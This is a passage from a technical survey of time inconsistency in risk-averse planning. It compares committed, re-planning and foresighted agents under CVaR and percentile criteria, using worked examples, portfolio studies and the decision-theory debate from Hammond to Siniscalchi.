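Caution lowered the cost in the worst data sets by 6 to 10 units beyond what learning achieved. It also lowered the mean cost, even compared with an agent that optimises the mean. This is possible because that agent optimises an average over all its models, whereas the test ran in a single true model, where a cautious plan may happen to do better. With 1,000 observations, caution instead raised the mean cost from 64.15 to about 65.2. The comparison again omits static CVaR.

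A Bayesian risk MDP ignores luck within a model. Ma, Chen and Xu (2024), in *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, apply one risk measure to chance within each model and another across the models, and repeat both at every step:

$$V_t(s,b)=\max_a\;\rho^{\text{out}}_{m\sim b}\Big(\rho^{\text{in}}_{s'\sim T_m}\big(R(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s',b')\big)\Big).$$

This recursion reduces to Lin and colleagues' when the inner measure is the expectation, and to the ordinary Bayes-adaptive one when both measures are expectations. An agent can therefore set its attitudes to ignorance and to luck separately. Ma and colleagues test the approach on a spread-betting problem and an inventory problem. In the betting problem, its results varied less than those of standard risk-averse and distributionally robust methods, especially with few past records.

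Two measures can compound within a single step, however. The treatment succeeds with probability 0.8 in one model and 0.4 in the other, and the two models are equally probable. If a success is worth 10 and the tail fraction is 0.5, model-only CVaR is 4 and total-return CVaR is 2. If the agent uses CVaR at 0.5 for both measures, the inner one values the treatment at 6 in the first model and 0 in the second. The outer one then depends only on the second model, so the treatment is worth 0, the same as one that never works.

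## How an agent that re-plans behaves

An agent with a nested criterion is time-consistent because it has given up the static criterion. An agent can instead keep the static criterion and reapply it after every observation, even if its plan changes. Economists began studying such agents in the 1950s, although the inconsistency they studied had a different cause.

### Three responses to inconsistency

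Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and discounts later pleasures according to how far away they are. The plan that is best today is generally no longer best when the person reconsiders it later, even if everything has gone as expected, because the remaining pleasures are all closer. The person is sure to keep the plan only if they discount at a constant rate. Strotz left risk out of the model to keep the problem simple.

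Strotz described three kinds of people, who correspond to the re-planning, committed and foresighted agents. The first do not notice the conflict and keep making new plans, which Strotz called being a spendthrift. The second notice it and bind themselves in advance. The third notice it but cannot bind themselves, so they choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out.

He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, give formal definitions, which carry over to the criteria $C_h$ that an agent applies after each history $h$. The committed agent maximises $C_0$ once and follows the resulting plan. The re-planning agent maximises $C_h$ after every history but carries out only the first action of each new plan. The foresighted agent follows a plan $\hat\pi$ with the property that

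$$\hat\pi(h)\in\arg\max_a\; C_h\big(a \text{ now},\ \hat\pi \text{ afterwards}\big)\qquad\text{for every } h .$$

It chooses only its present action and treats its later choices as facts to predict.

### What the reversal costs

In the three-model example with a tail fraction of 0.05, the committed agent's plan has a CVaR of 0.4 at the start. The re-planning agent plays safe after a warning, so its actual behaviour has a CVaR of 0 at the start. The foresighted agent also plays safe, because there is only one decision and no later one to predict. Its foresight matters only if it can act before the observation.

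Suppose an agent that foresees its change of plan can pay to commit itself to the risky action. The payment lowers the return in every model by the same amount, so the agent would pay up to 0.4 under CVaR and up to 1 under the percentile criterion. It would pay just as much to avoid seeing the warning, because without the warning it would choose the risky action. The re-planning agent would pay nothing for either arrangement, because it expects to keep its plan.

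The binding has to be strong because, once the warning arrives, the agent values the risky action at −2 and would pay up to 2 to be released. If the agent pays a high price for the binding, it also improves its worst outcomes at the expense of its average return, since binding raises the expected return only from 1.80 to 1.87.

Now suppose that, before the observation, the agent can instead accept a certain return of 0.2 and stop.

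| Agent | Before the observation | After a warning | CVaR at the start | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Declines the 0.2 | Risky | 0.4 | 1.87 |
| Re-planning | Declines the 0.2 | Safe | 0 | 1.80 |
| Foresighted | Accepts the 0.2 | No choice left | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The re-planning agent turns down 0.2 in favour of a plan worth 0.4 that it will not carry out. An agent that foresees this avoids the mistake, but it also gives up a 90 per cent chance of a return of 2.

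Foresight can even leave the agent worse off by its own initial criterion. Suppose the whole problem, including the offer of 0.2, arises only with probability 0.1, and the return is otherwise 2. Before the agent knows whether the problem will arise, the CVaR is 1.74 for the committed agent, 1.6 for the re-planning agent and 0.2 for the foresighted one. When the offer comes, the foresighted agent judges it at a fresh tail fraction of 0.05, which is already more cautious than its initial standard. Predicting its own later caution then makes it settle for less. He and Zhou make the same point about discounting. They report a case from O'Donoghue and Rabin in which people who foresee their own impatience act too early and end up with less long-run utility than people who do not. They conclude that there is no common standard for ranking the three types.

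### Drift and predictability

A re-planning agent's announced plan is a poor guide to its behaviour. In the three-model example, an observer who relies on the plan will be wrong whenever there is a warning. An observer who knows the agent's models, prior, tail fraction and data, how it breaks ties and when it re-plans can repeat its calculation and will always be right. The timing matters because, as Strotz pointed out, a person who reconsiders only at certain dates follows the current plan in between. If the agent in the example did not re-plan until after its action, it would take the risk.

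The re-planning agent is in one respect the easiest of the three to predict, because its next action depends only on the physical state, the posterior and the number of steps left. After a warning, it chooses the same action as an agent that began with probabilities of 0.9 on B and 0.1 on C and had never considered A. The committed agent has the same posterior but chooses differently because it started from a wider range of possibilities.

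The agent uses the same rule throughout, so it does not gradually acquire a new aim. It does move away from its original standard, and unlikely news moves it further. After each event that had a one-in-ten chance, its tail covers a tenth as much of the original probability as before.

Under total-return CVaR, the value the agent assigns to a fixed plan rises or stays the same on average as the agent learns, whereas an expected value has no such trend. For example, the risky plan is worth 0.4 at the start, 2 after "clear" and −2 after a warning, and the probability-weighted average of the later values is 1.6. The average cannot fall because, in the shortfall form of CVaR, the agent must use one target for all branches at the start but can later choose the best target for the branch it is in.

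### The direction of the reversals

The re-planning agent resets the tail fraction, so it is usually more cautious than its plan in bad branches and bolder in good ones. In good branches, however, it also sets a new, higher threshold, which pushes it toward caution. It starts to protect gains above the old threshold, which made no difference under the original plan.

On the path with a 5 per cent chance of death at every step, an agent can become bolder than its plan. With a tail fraction of 0.3, a reward of 1 that is $n$ steps away has a CVaR of $1-(1-0.95^n)/0.3$, as long as this is positive. The CVaR is 0.833 for one step, 0.675 for two and 0.525 for three. Suppose that after two steps the agent can stop with a reward of 0.8 or go one step further for a reward of 1. At the start, stopping is worth $0.8\times0.675=0.54$ and going on is worth 0.525, so the agent plans to stop. Once it has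 survived the two steps, stopping is worth 0.8 and going on is worth 0.833, so it continues.

The agent has the problem Strotz described, but caution causes it instead of impatience. Gagne and Dayan compare the discounting in this example to hyperbolic discounting, the standard model of impatience, but the pattern is reversed. Hyperbolic discounting is steepest over the shortest delays, so people plan to wait and then don't. In this example, the agent plans to stop and then continues because the proportional loss per step increases with distance.

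Not every observation causes a reversal. Under total-return CVaR, the committed agent minimises its expected shortfall from the original target, so it has no conflict with the re-planning agent if the action that looks best with a new target also minimises the shortfall from the old one. This always happens when one continuation is at least as good as the others in every possible outcome and has a strictly better CVaR at the new tail fraction. The agents also don't conflict if the observation arrives after the last decision. Gagne and Dayan note that the committed, nested and re-planning forms of CVaR coincide at a tail fraction of 1 and as the fraction approaches 0.

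### Plans that a foresighted agent can keep

A foresighted agent's plan is an equilibrium of a game between the agent's successive selves, each of which controls one action. According to *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (2016), researchers look for an equilibrium rather than an optimum because a strategy that is optimal from one starting point may not be optimal from a later one, so it is unclear what "optimal" should mean. He and Zhou trace the general theory to Björk and Murgoci, who treated discrete and continuous time separately.

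The agent can find such a plan by working backwards if there are finitely many steps and actions. The procedure for a model-only criterion is as follows.

1. After every history that ends in a last decision, choose the action with the best risk-adjusted value under the posterior for that history.
2. For each of these histories, record the expected reward still to come in every model, given that choice.
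3. Go back one step. For each action and each model, add the immediate reward to the average of the recorded numbers, then apply the risk measure across models and choose the best action.
4. Record the new list of expected rewards and repeat.

In symbols, step 3 is

$$\hat\pi(h)\in\arg\max_a\;\rho_{m\sim b_h}\Big(R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T_m(s,a,s')\,J_{has'}(\hat\pi,m)\Big).$$

The foresighted agent passes back plain expected rewards, one for each model, and adjusts for risk only once at each decision, so its caution does not compound. The recursion for a Bayesian risk MDP looks similar, but the nested agent passes back a value that already includes an adjustment for risk. The foresighted procedure also works for the total return if the agent passes back whole distributions of returns. In Gagne and Dayan's chain of unlikely events, where the nested agent accepts a certain loss of 4, a foresighted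 agent values going right at −0.005 and goes right.

A problem can have several equilibria when actions tie. Suppose that in the three-model example the risky action returns 0 in model C instead of −2. After a warning, the worst 5 per cent lies wholly in C, so both actions have a CVaR of 0 and the agent may take either. The plan's CVaR at the start is 0.8 if the agent would take the risky action and 0 if it would take the safe one. Both plans are equilibria, even though the risky action is never worse than the safe one. A foresighted agent therefore needs to know how its later self will break ties before it can decide what to do now.

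A plan of this kind may not exist when there are infinitely many actions. A small change in the present action can make a later self switch to a very different action, and the present self may then have no best choice. Björk and Murgoci left open the question of whether an equilibrium exists. *Existence of Markov equilibrium control in discrete time* (Bayraktar and Han, 2023) gives sufficient conditions on costs and transitions.

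The percentile criterion gives especially awkward results when an investor can trade continuously. He, Jiang and Kou (2020), in *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization*, study investors who maximise a percentile of their final wealth and know the probabilities of all returns. They consider strategies in which the amount in risky assets is a linear function of wealth, with a slope and intercept that may change over time.

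| Tail fraction | Equilibrium plans of this form |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only one: never hold risky assets |
| Exactly 0.5 (the median) | Many, each with a different guaranteed minimum wealth |
| Above 0.5 | None |

The first result is easier to understand over a very short period of length $\varepsilon$. If the investor will hold no risky assets afterwards, buying some for this period adds an expected gain proportional to $\varepsilon$ but a spread proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is much larger. The spread lowers every percentile below the median, so an investor maximizing one of those never buys any. It raises percentiles above the median, so an investor maximizing one of those always wants more risk. With the cautious fractions that motivate the percentile criterion, an investor with foresight therefore makes no risky investment, however good its average return.

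At the median, He and colleagues compare all three kinds of investor. The committed investor may hold arbitrarily large risky positions, and its wealth has a ceiling. The re-planning investor takes unlimited risk near the end and always has a lower median than the foresighted one. Re-planning leads to more risk here, so its tendency towards caution in the three-model example does not hold in general.

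Less work combines foresight with learning. *Time-inconsistent Markovian control problems under model uncertainty* (2020) comes close to doing this. At each step, the agent and an adversary who chooses the model both act knowing what the agent and adversary at every later step will do, and the solution is again found by working backwards from the end. The paper applies this to mean-variance investment, where the inconsistency comes from the variance rather than from a percentile or CVaR.

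### What happens as data accumulate

As evidence builds up, the posterior usually concentrates around one model. Under a model-only criterion, a plan then has almost the same expected return in every model that is still plausible, so the percentile or CVaR of those expected returns is close to their average. In the limit the agent maximises expected return, which is time-consistent.

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how quickly this happens for nested CVaR in a discounted MDP. They hold the plan fixed and compare its nested value with its true expected return as the number of observations $N$ grows. The nested value is lower on average, by an amount proportional to

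$$\frac{k_\alpha}{\sqrt N},\qquad k_\alpha=\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $z_\alpha$ the point with probability $\alpha$ below it. (They use $\alpha$ for the confidence level, converted here to the tail fraction.) The factor $k_\alpha$ is 0 for a tail fraction of 1, about 0.80 for 0.5 and about 2.06 for 0.05. Luck in the data adds a random error that also shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. With a fraction of 0.05 and a large data set, the nested value still exceeds the truth in at most about 2 per cent of cases.

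Their theorem concerns the nested value, and they do not study reversals. But a similar approximation applies to static model-only CVaR when the posterior is close to normal. If the plan's expected return has a posterior standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt N$, its CVaR is about $k_\alpha\sigma/\sqrt N$ below its mean. Suppose one plan has a mean that is higher by 0.1 and a $\sigma$ that is higher by 1. At a tail fraction of 0.05, the agent prefers the plan with the lower mean until it has about 425 observations. At 0.5, it switches after about 64. After the switch, caution no longer affects this choice and can affect only choices between plans with even closer means. Late reversals should therefore be rarer than early ones and lose less expected return.

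This argument requires data about the actions in question. Wang and Zhou assume that the number of observations of the plan's action in each state grows in proportion to the total number of observations, but a cautious agent may never try the action it is unsure about. In the three-model example, the safe action returns 0 in both B and C, so taking it gives no evidence about which is true. If the agent faces the same choice repeatedly after a warning, with the same unknown model, the probability of C stays at 0.1 and the agent always plays safe. Planning further ahead does not help, because a plan to try the risky action once and continue only if the return is positive still loses 2 in C, and the worst 5 per cent of outcomes all occur in C. If B is true, the agent gives up a return of 1 in every round. An agent committed to its initial plan would try the risky action once and learn whether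 B or C is true.

Wang and Zhou avoid such traps by randomizing. Before each episode, their agent draws a few models at random from the posterior and finds the plan with the best nested CVaR over that sample. It follows this plan for the whole episode and only then updates the posterior. For bandit problems, they set the sample size to $1/\alpha$, rounded up, which is 20 for a tail fraction of 0.05. In the repeated three-model example, the probability that none of the 20 draws would be C is $0.9^{20}$, about 0.12. In that case the agent would take the risky action, so it would soon learn whether B or C is true. Wang and Zhou prove that the total reward this approach loses, compared with always acting on the true model, grows more slowly than time, so the average loss goes to zero.

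More data does not remove reversals under a total-return criterion, because the randomness within the model remains even when the agent knows the model perfectly. Gagne and Dayan's two-stage problem has no unknown probabilities, yet a re-planning agent still abandons its plan there.

### Portfolio studies

*Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models* (Rudloff, Street and Valladão, 2014) measures how much an investor loses by re-planning. The investor has a safe asset with zero return and a risky asset that doubles or halves in value each period with equal probability. The criterion is a weighted average of expected final wealth and CVaR with a tail fraction of 0.05.

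With two periods, equal weights and a starting wealth of 1, the optimal plan first divides the money evenly between the risky and safe assets. If the risky asset rises, wealth is 1.5 and the plan moves it all into the risky asset. If the risky asset falls, wealth is 0.75 and the plan moves it all into the safe asset. After a rise, the investor can lose half and still have 0.75, which is no worse than the outcome after a fall, so the CVaR criterion does not limit the gamble. But an investor who re-plans after a rise moves everything into the safe asset, because the threshold is higher when the criterion is applied again from a wealth of 1.5.

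By the initial criterion, the plan scores 1.031, but the re-planning investor scores 0.938. It would have done better never buying the risky asset, which would score 1. Rudloff and colleagues argue on these grounds that the first decision of an inconsistent plan is itself suboptimal. They recommend a nested criterion, under which the investor always keeps everything in the safe asset. A foresighted investor would do the same here because it would expect to depart from the plan later. This would recover two thirds of the loss from re-planning, and committing to the original plan would recover all of it.

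Rudloff and colleagues express the loss as a percentage of the planned score, 9.09 per cent in this case, and repeat the calculation for other weights and longer horizons.

| Weight on CVaR | 2 periods | 4 periods | 6 periods | 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.4 | 13.6% | 20.9% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 28.1% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 33.0% | 42.8% | 42.6% |
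| 0.8 | 0% | 2.5% | 29.7% | 67.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The loss is zero when the investor considers only the mean. It is also zero when the investor considers only CVaR, because both the plan and the actual behaviour avoid the risky asset. When the investor considers both, the loss can be very large. However, the percentage depends on the level of returns. In the three-model example, the loss is 100 per cent of the planned value of 0.4, but if every return were higher by 10, the same reversal would be a loss of 4 per cent.

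In a study of pension planning, *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization*, Dang and Chen (2025) calibrate a market model to 88 years of US data. They compare committed investors with foresighted, or "time-consistent", ones, who must choose plans that their later selves will keep. They report that earlier studies of time-consistent plans for mean and CVaR found little or no improvement over a fixed mix of assets. The reason is that the time-consistent investor chooses a new shortfall threshold at every date to suit current wealth. Without new contributions, doubling wealth doubles the mean and CVaR of every strategy, so the best mix does not depend on wealth. A committed investor keeps the original threshold and adjusts the mix according to whether wealth is ahead of or behind it.

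Dang and Chen propose a different measure of risk. The investor names a disaster level in dollars, and the measure is the fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst, whose average equals that level. CVaR instead fixes the fraction and measures the average. The two measures lead to the same plans for committed investors but not for time-consistent ones, because the fixed dollar level limits how far the threshold can move. At the same mean final wealth, the new measure gives a better CVaR and better 5th and 95th percentiles, but a lower median. How much an agent loses by anticipating its own re-planning therefore depends on which part of the criterion stays fixed when it re-plans.

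The effect on caution also varies. In *Time-Consistent Asset Allocation for Risk Measures in a Lévy Market* (2023), foresighted investors are more conservative than committed ones over long horizons, but take noticeably more risk over short horizons under a percentile-based criterion.

### Simulated agents

In Gagne and Dayan's grid simulation, the committed agent always heads for the goal and the nested agent quits at once. A third agent applies CVaR with the same tail fraction, 0.18, in every square. It sets out for the goal but turns back if it is knocked down to the second or third row. When it turns back, it has already run some of the risk of the journey and also incurs the penalty for quitting. Judged by the criterion at the starting square, going on would have been better, but Gagne and Dayan do not report by how much. They compute the policies by dynamic programming, so this agent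 may be closer to a foresighted agent than to one that makes a new plan in each square.

In another of their simulations, an agent chooses repeatedly between options A and B and has to estimate from the results how likely each is to pay out. It has to take A for the first six trials, and A stops paying after the seventh. An agent with a tail fraction of 1 switches to B on trial 10, when its estimate for A falls below its estimate for B. With fractions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the switch comes on trials 11, 12 and 13. The more cautious agents stay longer with A, even though it looks worse on average, because they know less about B. This is a mild form of the trap in the repeated three-model example. It is not a reversal, because the agent compares the options afresh on each trial and makes no plan it could abandon.

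Gagne and Dayan also fitted this kind of model to the choices of 792 people in a two-stage task. Allowing for caution improved the fit for about 40 per cent of them, and many of that group had estimated tail fractions below 0.2. The committed, nested and fixed forms of CVaR fit the data equally well, so the task cannot show whether people re-plan.

Very little of this evidence concerns the agent in the three-model example, one that learns which model is true and re-plans with a percentile or CVaR over models. The portfolio studies and the grid simulations assume known probabilities. Wang and Zhou's agent learns, but they measure its rewards, not how often it departs from an earlier plan. None of these studies reports how often such an agent reverses a decision in a realistic problem, or how much it loses by doing so.

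## Whether abandoning the plan is irrational

Economists and philosophers disagree about whether reversals like the one in the three-model example are a fault. The argument against them is that a rational agent must maximise expected utility, the average of some fixed function of its results. If that argument is sound, CVaR and the percentile criterion are themselves irrational, and the reversal is only a consequence of using them.

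### Hammond's argument

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, studies behaviour in decision trees, whose branch points are choices, chance events with known probabilities, or moments when an uncertain fact becomes known. His argument has four premises.

1. The agent has some way of choosing in every tree that can be built from the consequences in question.
2. At any later point in a tree, it chooses as it would if the tree had begun there.
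3. The consequences it ends up with depend only on which consequences it could have reached, and not on the shape of the tree.
4. Its choices do not jump when probabilities change by a tiny amount.

The first three premises imply that the agent has a ranking of consequences that satisfies the independence axiom and a form of the sure-thing principle. If the fourth premise also holds, the agent must maximise expected utility.

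In the three-model example, the second premise implies that the choice after a warning cannot depend on what "clear" would have returned. The third requires an agent that chooses after the warning to get the same results as one that must fix its action beforehand. So the choice made beforehand cannot depend on the return after "clear" either. But under CVaR with a tail fraction of 0.05, that choice does depend on this return, because the risky plan is better if "clear" returns 2 and worse if it returns 0. An agent with this criterion must therefore violate the second premise or the third.

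Hammond calls the third premise "consequentialism", while Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, uses that name for the second. Siniscalchi points out that the second premise and dynamic consistency are together equivalent to the sure-thing principle and the usual updating rule. Someone who wants to model caution about unknown probabilities can therefore have any two of three things: a free choice of attitudes to uncertainty, the second premise, and dynamic consistency. The equivalence also makes Hammond's argument less persuasive to a person who adopts CVaR. That person has already rejected the sure-thing principle, and premises that amount to the principle give them no independent reason to accept it.

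Hammond later based the argument on avoiding regrettable consequences. This version requires a strict form of the sure-thing principle, under which an improvement in one branch must always make the whole plan better. The worst-case criterion therefore fails too, because a worst-case agent is indifferent between keeping its full return after "clear" and giving up half of it.

### Sure losses

The premises would be more persuasive if an agent that broke them did badly by its own standards. The blog essay *On The Independence Axiom* summarises the popular version of this claim, which is that anyone who notices the violation can exploit the agent as a "money pump".

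Such a pump is easy to build for the re-planning agent. Suppose the agent has a contract to take the safe action after a warning. Before the observation, a trader offers to change the contract to the risky action for a fee of 0.3. The change raises CVaR from 0 to 0.4, excluding the fee, so the agent accepts. If a warning comes, the trader offers to restore the original contract for a fee of 1. The agent now values the risky action at −2, so it accepts again.

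| Model | Return without trading | Return after the trades |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.7 |
| B | 0 | −1.3 |
| C | 0 | −1.3 |

The agent has lost money in every model, and the trader did not need to know more about the models than the agent did. The same two offers also work against an agent who uses the percentile criterion.

A committed agent pays the first fee and refuses the second offer. A foresighted agent that expects both offers refuses the first, because it foresees ending up with −1.3 after a warning. The pump therefore shows that an agent should foresee any re-planning it will do, but not that it should maximise expected utility. Siniscalchi accepts the narrower conclusion and treats naive re-planning as a form of bounded rationality, since it can lead to choices that are worse whatever happens.

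### Refusing free information

In the three-model example, foresight also has the embarrassing consequence that the agent would pay up to 0.4 to avoid seeing the warning. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, consider such behaviour absurd. They are criticising the view that it can be rational to prefer known odds to unknown ones, as many people do in Daniel Ellsberg's experiment.

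Ellsberg's urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. An agent judges each bet on a ball drawn from the urn by its lowest expected payoff over all the possible mixtures. A bet that pays 10 on red or yellow wins with probability 2/3, so it is worth 6.67. A bet that pays 10 on black or yellow wins with a probability between 1/3 and 1, so it is worth only 3.33. The agent prefers the first bet. Now suppose that before choosing, it learns that the ball is not yellow. The probability of black is then between 1/3 and 1, and that of red is between 0 and 2/3. The bet on black or yellow is still worth 3.33, but the bet on red or yellow is worth nothing, so the agent switches to the second bet. If it foresees this, it will prefer to choose without learning whether the ball is yellow.

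This agent does not use a tail fraction, but the example is relevant to model-only CVaR because that criterion is also the lowest expectation over a set of priors.

Siniscalchi replies that the two options differ in commitment as well as information, because choosing early lets the agent act on its present preferences. To test whether the agent dislikes information itself, one would have to let it commit to any plan in either case. Information could not hurt it then, because it could always commit to a plan that ignores what it learns. Moreover, the information in the urn example is worthless even to a consistent agent, since the agent can place the same bets without it. The warning in the three-model example is worthless for the same reason, as there is nothing to decide after "clear". The foresighted agent gives up 0.4 in order to commit.

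The two values differ in a variation on the urn. The agent chooses between a bet that wins on black or yellow and one that wins only on red. If it can choose after learning whether the ball is yellow, it can win on both red and yellow. For an agent that can commit, the information raises the guaranteed value from 3.33 to 6.67. An agent that can't commit will switch from red to black on learning that the ball is not yellow. Its guaranteed value stays at 3.33, so the information adds nothing. Siniscalchi mentions a richer example in which the information still has some value without commitment.

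Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject commitment as an excuse. They argue that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is fighting an urge that reflection can't remove, whereas a decision model is a mental construct that its user can revise. Siniscalchi agrees that preferences should survive reflection, but argues that if the agent has reflected and is still content with them, the critic is only expressing a different taste. This answers the charge that the agent should be embarrassed, but it sets a low standard, because any criterion passes if its user is content. The standard is also awkward to apply when one person chooses the criterion and a machine or an employee applies it. The person who set the tail fraction can compare the plan with the reversal, and may well find that one of them is not what they meant.

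A foresighted agent that values commitment would prefer, by its own initial standard, not to reverse its choice. It accepts the reversal because it has no way to bind itself, so Siniscalchi's defence doesn't apply when commitment is easy.

### Robustness instead of aversion

The charge appeared in a 2009 special issue of *Economics and Philosophy* together with several replies. In one, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler ask whether it is always rational to satisfy Savage's axioms. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that economists have not shown that ambiguity aversion is a rational response to ambiguity. But Nehring notes that if ambiguity aversion is rational, the difficulties over time may be real, and people may have to get used to them.

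Nehring's own proposal starts from a weaker kind of judgement. The agent has a set of reasonable priors and judges one option better than another only if it is better under every prior. These judgements do not reverse. In the three-model example, both plans give the same return after "clear", so only the return after a warning affects the comparison. If the risky plan is better under a given prior at the start, the risky action is therefore still better under that prior after a warning.

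Often, however, the better action depends on the prior. The risky action is better under priors that give B more than twice the weight of C, and worse under priors that give B less than twice the weight of C. The agent then needs a further rule for choosing between options it can't rank, and if it applies that rule again after each observation, the reversal can recur.

Nehring argues that a rational rule of this kind must depend on which other options are available. Nehring's example is a version of Pascal's wager with $m$ rival gods. If one of them exists, following the right faith is worth 9, following a wrong one −11 and a secular life −10. Faith may look attractive when there is only one god to choose. With several, there is no reason to favour one faith over another, so the choice is in effect random and has an expected value of $-11+20/m$ if one of the gods exists. With more than 20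 faiths, this is worse than a secular life, which is also better if there is no god. Hammond's premises imply a single ranking that does not change with the options available, so Nehring's agent violates them.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that the Bayesian method leaves basic questions open, such as what makes beliefs reasonable and how agents should form them.

### Letting unrealised branches count

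Edward McClennen rejects the second premise, as does Mark Machina, writing in 1989 about risks with known probabilities. They hold that a later choice may depend on branches that did not occur, so it can be rational to carry out a plan because it was the best plan. McClennen calls this resolute choice. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he notes that Hammond's principle requires an agent working through a tree to reach the same consequences as one that picks a whole plan at the outset, a requirement that a committed agent meets by definition.

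Critics find it strange that an outcome that can no longer happen should affect a choice. Two committed agents may see the same warning, hold the same posterior and face the same two actions with the same possible payoffs, yet one takes the risk and the other doesn't, because "clear" would have given one of them 2 and the other nothing.

The defence is that the agent undertook to limit its losses over the worst 5 per cent of all cases, not in the warning branch alone. How much of that 5 per cent falls in the warning branch depends on what happens outside it. Under the second premise, the agent must ignore this. Doing so is reasonable if the later situation should be judged on its own, as when a new person bears the consequences. It is less reasonable when the same person bears all the risks and chose the original standard for all the cases together.

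### Changing the update rule

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) preserves the first plan by changing how the agent learns. The agent also judges options by their lowest expectation over a set of priors. After an observation, it applies Bayes' rule to only some of those priors, chosen so that the rest of the original plan stays optimal. Which priors it keeps depends on its preferences, what it has observed and the options it had. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends the approach to other kinds of ambiguity aversion and to regret-based criteria. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms, which the researchers describe as easy to implement.

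Model-only CVaR fits this approach. In the three-model example with a tail fraction of 0.05, the set contains every prior that gives C a probability of at most 0.2. Some of these make C certain after a warning, so an agent that updated the whole set would choose the safe action. A plan-preserving agent drops every prior that would give C a probability above 1/3 after the warning. Under the priors that remain, the risky action has an expected return of at least 0, so it is at least as good as the safe one.

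The drawback is that the agent's beliefs about B and C depend on what it would have earned in A. If "clear" returns 0 instead of 2, the best initial plan is to play safe, and the agent can keep the whole set. After the same warning, it now treats any probability of C between 0 and 1 as possible.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate the problem with a sunk cost. Before a draw from Ellsberg's urn, an agent can pay 3 to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the agent bets on black or red for a prize of 10. Paying and planning to bet on red guarantees an expected $6.67-3=3.67$, while the best plan without paying is to bet on black, which guarantees 3.33. The agent therefore pays. To keep to its plan after learning that the ball is not yellow, it must discard all priors that give red a probability below 1/6, so that red and black have the same guaranteed chance of winning.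 If the price had been 4, the agent would not have paid, and it would have kept all its priors and bet on black. So its bet depends on an expense it can't recover. Siniscalchi replies that the expense has no direct effect, since it only determines which plan was best at the start.

Siniscalchi has a different objection, that ambiguity is supposed to reflect the agent's information. In one of his examples, an agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If yellow would have paid a prize, the agent then has almost no doubt about the balance of black and red, but if yellow would have paid nothing, it keeps all its initial doubt, even though it received the same information.

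This objection does not apply, he adds, when the agent's preferences rest on a single probability distribution, because the agent can then violate the second premise without distorting its beliefs. That favours the other methods of preserving a CVaR plan. An agent that stores the distance to its target keeps an undistorted posterior, and only its caution depends on the branches that did not occur. An agent with a set of priors can also keep all of them if it records, for each prior, the value that its plan would have obtained in the branches that did not occur, and includes that value in every later comparison. In the three-model example, the lowest total over the set is then still 0.4 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one.

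### Restricting the set of priors

Epstein and Schneider keep the second premise and admit only rectangular sets of priors. For Ellsberg's urn, such a set must include every combination of the probability of yellow from one mixture with the odds of black against red from another. An agent that will learn whether the ball is yellow must then allow for anything from 10 to 90 black balls, although it knows that there are 30. The value of the bet on red or yellow falls from 6.67 to 0, so the agent chooses black or yellow from the start and never changes its mind, but it achieves this consistency by ignoring the known number of black balls. The set also depends on which observations the agent expects, so an unexpected one can make its choices inconsistent again.

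### Criteria made to fit a plan

If consistency is all that matters, it is easier to choose later preferences under which the initial plan remains optimal. He and Zhou review research on finding such preferences, given an agent's initial ones. The construction that Shapiro and Li published in November 2026 provides them for any plan that no alternative beats outright, under both the percentile criterion and CVaR. It builds the later criteria from the plan itself, whereas in the framework of Pichler and colleagues the later criteria may depend on the data but not on the decisions.

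The construction can support either action after a warning. It supports the risky action by comparing the two only in model B, where the safe action earns 1 less, and the safe action by comparing them only in model C, where the risky action earns 2 less. In each case, the plan is optimal under the later criterion built for it. The posterior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 don't affect this result, as long as neither is zero.

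The construction would even support a third action that returned −1,000 in B and 0.01 in C, since that action is slightly better than the other two in C. Its expected return after a warning is about −900, yet an agent that planned this action and carried it out would be consistent under the matching criterion.

Shapiro and Li note that their measures are not law-invariant, so two continuations with the same distribution of returns can receive different values. Their theorem therefore replaces the agent's later judgement in the three-model example with one that nobody had a reason to hold, rather than resolving the conflict between the agent's two judgements. Consistency alone is too weak a requirement, and a critic of reversals has to explain where the later criterion should come from. A committed agent can explain this, because it judges each continuation by its contribution to the criterion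 that selected the plan, and so can a re-planning agent, because it applies the same criterion to its latest beliefs.

### What a designer has to give up

Someone who builds or instructs a cautious agent might want it to use ordinary Bayesian updating, keep a fixed level of caution, and carry out its plan. Each position gives up something different.

| Position | What gives way | What the designer must provide |
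|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (Hammond) | Caution defined by a share of worst cases | A utility function |
| Commitment (Machina, McClennen) | Fixed caution, since the later tail fraction depends on branches that did not occur | A memory of the target or of the original factors |
| Plan-preserving updates (Hanany and Klibanoff) | Ordinary updating | A record of the first plan and of the options it was chosen from |
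| Foresight (Siniscalchi) | Plan stability, since the agent rejects plans it would not carry out | Accurate predictions of the agent's later choices |
| Rectangular priors (Epstein and Schneider) | The original set of beliefs | The order of observations, known in advance |

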